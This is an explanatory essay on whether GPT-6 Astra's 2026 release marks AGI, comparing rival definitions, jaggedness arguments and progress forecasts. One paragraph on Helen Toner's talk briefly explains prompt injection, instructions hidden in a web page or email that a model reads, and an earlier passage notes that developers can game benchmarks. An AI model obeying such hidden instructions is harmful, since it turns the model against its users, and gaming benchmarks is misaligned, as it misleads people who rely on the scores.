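OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the head of the company that made its chips had both said that AGI was here. Critics disagreed at once. Both sides had the same test scores, and they argued mostly about what general intelligence is.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said he expected either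 the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognize, but the idea had turned out to be "blurry".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. It was his second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

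Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports these figures and rightly adds that they don't make the claim false. But Nvidia's ties to OpenAI are a good reason to want evidence from somebody else.

It is hard to say what evidence would be enough to show that AGI had arrived, because Huang gave no definition of it. The Next Web writes that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, found no specific definition or test in either man's statement. Brockman's comment in his interview that people have their own definitions is consistent with that finding.

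Brockman did take a position on memory. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning, while current ones only write things down, he called the difference a detail. In his view, a system has to learn from its user and adapt, but it doesn't matter whether its memories are stored in the network's weights or in a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree. They gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories and regard notes as a workaround.

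### Gary Marcus and the ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued that earlier claims of AGI's arrival confused high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

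Marcus does have a test of his own. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
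| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide, allowing roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. The list has no physical tasks because neither man wanted the bet to depend on robot hardware. Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so Brundage's side is a fair bet only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

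When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (his notes are reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That may already have been too strict for a couple of them. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with fewer moves than most people, though the task calls for "almost any" video game, which includes much bigger ones. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. That resembles a single success at the last task on the list, but a later clarification of the bet proposes a standard of 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

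The passing mark is also odd. An AI that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts do would pass six tasks, and would still need to match the best people alive at two more. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right. It also accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The accusation is less fair to Marcus, whose list is about 20 months older than Astra, although he later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

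A more basic problem with using the list against Huang is that failing it can't, in general, be evidence that generality is absent, because nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail. Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that failing would be evidence against it.

### Astra and the rival definitions

The AGI Society published its comparison on September 10. The Society states that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and measures Astra against a long list of candidates, including tests of conversation, robotics and driving. For two of the best-known tests, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. These are Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its design doesn't explain. The Society also warns against crediting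 Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model produced.

Part of the confusion comes from conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by breadth alone and thinks AGI arrived with language models, because a system that has learned to predict text can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. People's abilities don't depend on language in this way, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics.

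Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. This condition has little to do with the breadth or level of the system's abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires both. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes him defining AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

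The entries below show how Astra measures up against a selection of definitions and tests. Those for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test come from the AGI Society, and the others are judgments based on published results.

| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of abilities | Meets it, as did models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Very probably fails |
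| METR | Nearly all non-physical work, as well as an expert | Fails: none of Epoch AI's 11 tasks reached an employee's standard |
| Hassabis | Pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Fails, for the same reason |
| Bach | Learning well from far less text and computing | Fails |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | No ruling; Marcus knew of no successes |
| Imitation Game | Conversation like a person's | Evidence only from earlier models |
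| Lovelace Test | Creating something its design doesn't explain | Evidence only from earlier models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult in ten domains | No published score |
| Burnell and colleagues | At least the human median in ten faculties | No published score |
| Coffee Test | Making coffee in a random kitchen | No published result |

Astra clearly meets only the most permissive definition here, and that definition gives little reason to date AGI's arrival to September 2026. Most of the definitions it clearly fails require expert work. Most people probably have in mind a standard between these, which is whether Astra can do what an ordinary educated adult can do. Two research groups have written tests for this, but nobody has published Astra's results on either.

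ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of general intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age, points out that its games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and he suspects that "there will never be a single test" for something general.

### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further than Walsh. Seven months before Astra, they argued that general intelligence isn't something a system either has or lacks.

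They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Very simple creatures succeed at some goals, and no finite being succeeds at all of them, so generality is a matter of degree. People, for example, would fail at almost everything in the deep sea, and they can't dodge softballs while hovering or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Few researchers would object to this, but it already poses a difficulty for Huang, because something that comes in degrees arrives on a particular day only if somebody has chosen a threshold.

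Anyone who used a formula to set the threshold would have to sort all possible tasks into types, weight each type and decide how much a bad failure at one should lower the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that puts a system's intelligence at 3.56. Another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different number, and no fact about the world would make one of them correct.

A single capacity underlying all the others would solve this problem, since it could be measured instead. They doubt that one exists, and side with Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences. This is the weakest step in the argument as a claim about people, because their scores on different mental tests correlate strongly. But the argument doesn't need it. Even if IQ tests measure a general capacity in humans, they might not measure one in AI. Language models can score above the human average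 on such tests, and nobody thinks this settles what else the models can do.

Their last premise is that AI differs from humans in architecture and training and has no evolutionary history. They conclude that it is "highly unlikely to replicate every human capacity" and will combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one subject. They call this "strange intelligence".

"Highly unlikely" is too strong, given their own distinctions. They say an intelligence can be inwardly familiar, working by the same mechanisms as ours, or outwardly familiar, acting like us. A different architecture guarantees only that AI will be inwardly strange, as Deep Blue was at chess. Predicting lasting gaps in what AI can do also requires a reason why its own methods will keep falling short at particular tasks.

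### What an obvious error proves

The most useful part of the paper is about the mistakes AI systems make. Researchers can get an image-recognition network to label a photograph as something else entirely by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Marcus and other critics took such cases as evidence that the network only superficially understood what it was labelling. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks respond consistently to features of these images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

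If intelligence consists of many separate abilities rather than a single quantity, one absurd mistake shows a specific weakness, not a general lack of intelligence. Likewise, an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. Neither Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 nor its botched pilot experiment for Epoch AI is enough on its own to establish whether it has general intelligence.

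By this reasoning, a few bad examples don't rule a system out, but a long record of failures across many kinds of task is still evidence about its range. The reasoning also depends on treating breadth as a matter of degree. Hassabis's definition requires a system to be consistent across everything people can do, with hardly any exceptions, so one lasting gap in an ordinary ability would count heavily against it. He and Schwitzgebel could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a given error matters.

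### Schneider's savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on a forthcoming paper by Susan Schneider, *The Global Brain Argument*. Schneider calls a system "strict AGI" if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A savant system exceeds that standard in at least one ability and falls below it in others.

Astra can't be a strict AGI because it is too good at some tasks to pass as human. It can do in one attempt a physics calculation that takes an expert most of a day. Schneider makes the same point about older chatbots. Even after fixing all their weaknesses, developers would have to make them worse at some things to reach strict AGI.

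She therefore warns that people who expect machines to become just like us before they surpass us may wait for a stage that never comes, and miss a system that is already more capable than they are in dangerous ways. The warning holds even if AI ends up with every human ability. A system that matches people at its worst ability and far exceeds them at the rest would be neither a savant nor a strict AGI.

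Chilson and Schwitzgebel have some reservations about the word because it comes from "savant syndrome", a label that many autistic people object to, partly because of the stereotypes behind it. They also disagree with one possible reading of Schneider, on which AI might reach an overall human level by an unusual route. They think there is no single scale of intelligence with a top and a human level partway up.

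### What a rough ordering can still do

One can accept all this and still think it useful to call one system more intelligent than another. People rank cities by how pleasant they are to live in without an exact formula, and some of those comparisons are easy.

Take the three imaginary models from the discussion of the general factor. They scored 80, 140 and 200 in mathematics, 70, 110 and 150 in writing, and 20, 35 and 50 on spatial puzzles, against a human baseline of 100. Suppose we combine these into one score, with mathematics and writing sharing equally whatever weight the puzzles don't get:

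| Weight of puzzles | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 107 | 150 |
| 40% | 53 | 89 | 125 |
| 80% | 31 | 53 | 75 |

Each model is better than the one before at everything, so Model 3 beats Model 2 and Model 2 beats Model 1 whatever the weights. It therefore makes sense to say that models are getting more intelligent. But whether and when they pass humans depends on the weights. Model 2 is the first to pass them in the top row, Model 3 is the first in the middle row, and no model passes them in the bottom row.

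A rough scale is therefore good enough for talking about progress, but not for the purpose Huang had in mind. A claim that AI has every human ability avoids the problem, because it doesn't require weighting some abilities against others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call the human standard anthropocentric, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. This is a fair point about intelligence in general, but most people asking about AGI want to know whether a machine could do their job, or run a company or a laboratory without them. Those questions are about human tasks, so human tasks are the right thing to test, even if human abilities aren't the essence of intelligence.

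### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is a mistake to call humans general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he and three co-authors argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the greatest chess player ever but loses easily to an ordinary computer. They write that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

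They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system can learn to outperform humans at anything humans do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never end.

Their main argument for specialization is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. For example, suppose a program is given today's weather, wet or dry, and predicts tomorrow's. If all four combinations of today and tomorrow are equally likely, a program that always predicts no change is right half the time, and so is one that always predicts a change. Either program can do better than that only if the weather follows a pattern that matches its rule.

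The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem. It is a much weaker argument against a machine with every human ability, because human tasks come from one world and share a lot of structure. LeCun and his co-authors cite AlphaFold, a system built only to predict the shapes of proteins, as proof of what specialization can achieve. In the mathematics olympiad, however, general language models soon did better than the specialized systems before them. The paper allows for a broad system that sends each task to a specialized part of itself, but a user would have trouble telling such a system from a general intelligence.

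Speed of learning is a less clear-cut measure than they suggest, though it would reveal weaknesses that a test of existing skills misses. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human but cost many times more per game, so whether it learned faster depends on whether one counts moves or money. Before its first game, Astra had also read more than any person could, and Bach would count all that reading too. Researchers would have to choose which new skills to time, so they would still need the list they hoped to avoid. The paper leaves open what makes a task useful enough to include.

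The proposal is also more ambitious than its emphasis on specialization implies, because a system that can learn to beat people at anything they do would have the potential for every human ability and more.

### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis answered LeCun in a post on X in December 2025. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* sets out their argument and replies to it.

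Hassabis claims that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and in his view a brain could likewise learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He doesn't claim that people have universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in a 2007 paper as acting intelligently across all computable environments.

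LeCun and his co-authors reply that real brains never have enough time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, and the fraction is extremely small. There are 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones, and over 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort them into two groups. Almost none of those ways follow any rule, so a person could learn one only by memorizing the whole list, and could memorize very few in a lifetime.

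But hardly anybody would want to learn them, which makes this a strange reason to call people narrow. LeCun's standard is so strict that nobody meets it. Hassabis's excludes almost nothing, because with unlimited time and memory a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, including one that learns. People seem general because they can learn so much in a few years from limited experience, and neither standard measures that.

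Roman Yampolskiy had already argued in 2021, as LeCun does, that people are not general intelligences. He concluded that human-level AI and AGI are different things, and that researchers are wrong to use the terms interchangeably. LeCun and his co-authors want to give up generality as a goal, but Yampolskiy keeps it and defines AGI as an agent that can learn anything learnable, including what only animals can do now. By that definition, Huang's post would be premature even if an AI could match people at everything they do.

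## Rival forecasts of whether the unevenness will last

Some forecasters plot AI's ability as a single line that rises to the human level and past it. Others expect different abilities to improve at different speeds, so that AI could spend years far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others. The two groups can agree on today's test scores, and even on where AI will end up, but still expect very different paths from one to the other.

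### From preschooler to automated researcher

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known chart of AI progress as a single line. The chart, in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, puts GPT-2 (2019) level with a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) with an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) with a smart high-school student. The line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

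Aschenbrenner's trend line tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that each grows about threefold a year, for a combined growth of about tenfold. His best guess was that effective compute would increase by a factor of 100,000 between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, roughly as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He reasoned that if the first increase took models from a preschooler's level to a high-school student's, a second should produce something like an expert colleague.

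Aschenbrenner also expected developers to remove some obvious handicaps, which he called "unhobbling". The models of 2024 had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, and couldn't work independently on a project for a week. He admitted that GPT-4 was "still somewhat uneven", but blamed most of its limitations on handicaps like these, which he thought were mostly known and fairly easy to fix. He also called the comparison with children highly imperfect, said his error bars were large, and allowed that robotics might take longer.

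Much of this has held up well. Models now think before they answer, operate computers and work alone for hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected it to be slower, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) most of all. These findings concern speed, and AI can improve quickly without improving evenly. For example, models' long-term memory, the first handicap on Aschenbrenner's list, still consists mostly of notes.

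The chart's vertical axis is harder to defend, because the estimates of compute give no basis for matching a model to a school year. By Aschenbrenner's own account, GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, yet it could barely count to five. Placing GPT-2 on a single scale requires deciding which of these facts determines its label.

### The drop-in remote worker

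Aschenbrenner expected all this to lead to a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a company like a new employee, read its documents, message colleagues and spend weeks on a project alone. Less capable models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a business, but a drop-in worker would take almost none, so companies might quickly go from using AI a little to using it for whole jobs. If that happened, small differences between AI's abilities would hardly matter to employers.

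Epoch AI came close to testing Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in worker when it tried models on its own staff's work, and no model did any task to an employee's standard. His deadline is still a year away, and scores on those tasks can rise quickly, as Anthropic's did. But the same models excel at calculations in theoretical physics, so a drop-in worker evidently needs more than expert-level ability at some hard tasks.

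In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he accepts that jobs will change radically. He makes a partial exception for self-improving AI, which he takes seriously as a possible break with the past.

### Automated research that fills the gaps

That exception is Aschenbrenner's other argument, which matters much more for whether the gaps will last. Once AI can do AI research, he writes, millions of automated researchers could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and solve whatever problems still prevent the automation of everything else. The argument works even if AI is very uneven at the time. A system that can't fold a shirt or calm an angry customer might still be good enough at programming and running experiments to work out how its successor could learn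 to do both.

Forecasters who find this convincing therefore watch programming more closely than any average of abilities. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers now. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, their gain in speed over working unaided is 1. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend, so two doublings would make the gain 4 and the engineers five times as fast. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was already speeding up research.

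The main difficulty is that research requires many abilities. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly, and people take as long as before to do the other 10%. Research then goes ten times faster, and making the AI better at its 90% adds nothing. To make research go a hundred times faster, AI would have to do 99% of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons some of the work might stay slow: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. In a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, Astra mistook its own setup error for a finding, which suggests that interpreting results is also part of this slow work.

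The same report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. They put it at 18%, even in scenarios where AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. Such progress would be a threefold acceleration, far less than the tenfold one Aschenbrenner considers plausible.

Closing some gaps may also require data from the outside world that research on a computer can't supply. A thousand automated researchers would still have to wait five years to learn whether a five-year business strategy worked. But they might invent ways of learning from much less experience, as people do, which would help with nearly every gap. The argument depends on whether AI research requires the abilities AI lacks and whether better algorithms can make up for scarce outside data, and neither is known.

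### Toner's four causes

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave the fullest case for plotting AI progress as many lines in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She calls Aschenbrenner's scale of school years "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". As a counterexample, she notes that the best models in 2024 scored around 50% on PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. She gives four reasons to expect this unevenness to continue.

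Some tasks are easier to check than others, which is also the best explanation of why the same models do much better at mathematics than at office work. Toner's example of a task that is hard to check is planning a child's summer. The parent has to choose camps that fit together, considering their lengths, their reviews and the plans of the child's friends. None of this is intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say what a training program should reward.

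Tasks also differ in how easily one can give a model the context. A codebase is already text, whereas one of Toner's colleagues, who manages research grants, has to deal with several clumsy university portals and partly outdated guidance, and to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. An AI that mastered all this at Georgetown would have to start again elsewhere, but so would a human administrator, who would pick it up within months. AI probably lacks the ability to learn on the job, so this cause of unevenness may disappear if developers solve long-term memory.

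The third cause is adversaries. A scientist using AI wants it to work, but customers, hackers and enemy armies may want it to fail. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model in a web page or email that it reads. Average performance is a poor guide in such settings, because an attacker looks for the rare input that breaks the system and can then use it on every copy. People are also vulnerable to fraud, but a message that fools one person won't fool everyone.

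Finally, Toner thinks the line between physical and cognitive work is blurrier than definitions of AGI suggest. An event planner can do most of the job on a computer, but will do it worse without ever walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, once had a takeaway container taped to his laboratory equipment. A senior colleague could advise him by video, which would count as a "cognitive" task, but the advice would draw on decades of tinkering by hand. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience giving equally good advice. Her guess is reasonable, but AI has gone on to do many things that people found hard to imagine.

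Toner does not predict that the gaps will be permanent. She says that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run, and with its being very disruptive in the short run. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will eventually even out, but for a long time there are swirls of very hot and very cold fluid, and anyone inside the box would care a great deal about where they were. Her disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about whether one can disregard this transition and consider only the end state.

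### The weakest ability limits the whole

Ethan Mollick makes a related argument about work in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, late 2025). He writes that a system is only as functional as its worst components, so a small weakness can prevent AI from taking over a task it otherwise does superbly. His best example is a study in which GPT-4.1 redid 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. It screened over 146,000 citations and did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, more accurately than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, but because of them an expert still had to handle the exceptions.

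Mollick's argument about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt full automation, but it doesn't show that AI's effects will be small. Even if an expert has to spend a week on the exceptions, the reviews take a tiny fraction of the labour they used to. Some of the bottlenecks also aren't missing abilities. Drug trials, for instance, need patients and time however good the AI is.

Weaknesses also attract attention. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. Until late 2025, models made presentation slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. Slides improved suddenly when Google released an image generator good enough to draw each one as a picture. The models had already been able to summarize a book for over a year. Mollick expects many such sudden improvements, with little warning. The gap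 on ARC-AGI-3 closed within six months, which looks like another example.

Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays about the same size while the jagged outline of AI's abilities keeps growing, until even its lowest points lie beyond the human outline. AI is then better than people at everything, though still much worse at some things than at others. Mollick replies that some gaps may not close on this schedule, and his main candidate is long-term memory.

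### Barak's two drawings

The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *The shape of AGI* (2023) illustrates the two possibilities with cartoons. In one, models progress from student to professional to expert, with all their skills at about the same level. In the other, each model's skills are spread over the whole range. Barak thought GPT-4 fitted the second. It beat the median on 20 of the advanced exams American high-school students take but was so bad at tic-tac-toe that it failed to recognize that it had lost, a combination very few people would show.

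Barak didn't dispute that AI's overall ability would keep rising with computing power. He defined AGI as a system that does most tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. He expected humans and AI to remain incomparable for a long time after AGI arrived, perhaps longer than it took to develop. He therefore expected firms to reorganize around AI's particular skills instead of replacing workers with machines. He cited a finding that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. That finding is weak evidence about AI's future effect on jobs, because the machines involved were much narrower than today's models.

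Another of his drawings, which is useful for reading graphs of AI progress, shows five abilities that each jump from low to high at a different time, next to their average, which rises gently. A smooth line on an overall index is therefore what one would expect if the abilities it combines were improving in jumps, though someone who saw only the average might conclude that a single underlying ability was improving steadily.

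### Illustration: the chance of reaching every ability

Forecasters who agree on how likely AI is to gain each human ability can still disagree on how likely it is to gain them all. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of gaining each of ten abilities by some date. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that AI gains them all is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If AI will gain either all of them or none, the chance is 90%.

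The truth is probably in between. Imagine an 80% chance that progress stays fast, in which case each ability has a 99% chance, and a 20% chance that progress stalls, in which case each has a 54% chance. Every ability still has a 90% chance overall, but they now share a common cause:

| Number of abilities | Independent | Common cause | Move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% | 90% |
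| 100 | 0.003% | 29% | 90% |

The second and third rows show the effect of dividing human ability more finely while keeping the 90% chance for each part. The lower totals are partly an illusion, because dividing the same abilities differently doesn't change how likely AI is to have them all. If sight and hearing are independent and perception as a whole has a 90% chance, each of them must have about a 95% chance, and the total for the list doesn't change. But few people adjust their estimates this way, so a long list tends to make a superset look less likely than a short one does.

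The strong general factor in benchmark scores isn't enough to tell which column of the table is right, because that depends on whether abilities reach the human level by the same date. Money, chips and better general algorithms make the right-hand column more likely, while obstacles specific to one ability, such as the lack of an automatic way to check results, make the left-hand column more likely.

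### Illustration: how far ahead the best ability will be

Now suppose that AI's abilities are spread evenly from 3 standard deviations below the human average to 2 above, and that each gains 1 a year:

| Year | Lowest ability | Average | Highest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

AI's average ability passes the human level after six months, but AI has every human ability only after three years. By then its best ability is 5 standard deviations above the human average, a level about one person in 3.5 million reaches if scores follow a normal distribution. These numbers illustrate Pueyo's view that AI will come to have every human ability and more, even though its unevenness never shrinks.

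The result is sensitive to the assumption that all abilities improve at the same speed. If the lowest ability gains half as much a year as the others, it takes six years to catch up with humans, and the highest is then at 8. If it gains twice as much, it takes 18 months, and the highest is at 3.5. If it doesn't improve at all, AI never becomes a superset, however high its average goes. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index would also be misleading in the equal-speed case. With six evenly spaced abilities and scores capped at 3, it would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 over the three years, although the real spread had stayed the same.

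### Time horizons in different fields

METR has the best data on whether different fields really do improve at the same speed. In software, the length of task that models complete half the time (their 50% time horizon) doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made rougher estimates for other fields from published benchmark scores:

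| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use looks like the second illustration. If it is 50 times behind software and both fields double every four months, it needs between five and six doublings, or just under two years, to reach software's current level. As long as both keep that pace, the ratio and the delay stay the same. Some of the gap may have had a simple cause, since the designers of one of these benchmarks traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks.

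The horizon of Tesla's driving software takes 20 months to double. In that time, a field that doubles every four months doubles five times, so the ratio between the two horizons grows 16-fold. Machines may still drive as well as people or better, because a horizon doesn't measure their performance against people's. A skill that improves slowly can pass the human level early if it starts near it.

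METR found no field in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. But it warns that benchmarks tend to cover skills that are easy to score and therefore easy to train on, and that they mostly leave out skills central to management and nursing. Only one field had very short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether lagging fields catch up or stagnate. It adds that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

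These figures are from 2025, and no equally broad comparison covers the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its test has too few tasks that long. Shorter estimates are uncertain too, such as Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which has a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 (METR, 2026).

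Models are uneven within a field too. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were a good measure of difficulty for a model, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance of success on most of these tasks.

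Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found smoother progress in their study of office work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found a "rising tide" of steady improvement across the board and little sign of "crashing waves", sudden jumps in a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

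This is the best evidence here for the single line, at least across ordinary writing and analysis. But Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so they left out many areas where one would expect a gap, including images, the subject of Mollick's example of a lurch.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts give very different dates for single tasks, all tasks and all jobs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked newer questions in April and May 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports:

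| Survey | What AI can do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Single tasks, such as building a payment site or fine-tuning a language model | 2028 or earlier |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success | 2030 |
| 2026 | At least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

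The 69-year gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts defined the question as whether machines "could be built" to do the work, which concerns only capability. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a general trend, while "every occupation" makes them consider individual jobs, such as surgeon, plumber and priest. If so, the same researchers hold both kinds of forecast and give one or the other depending on how the question is worded.

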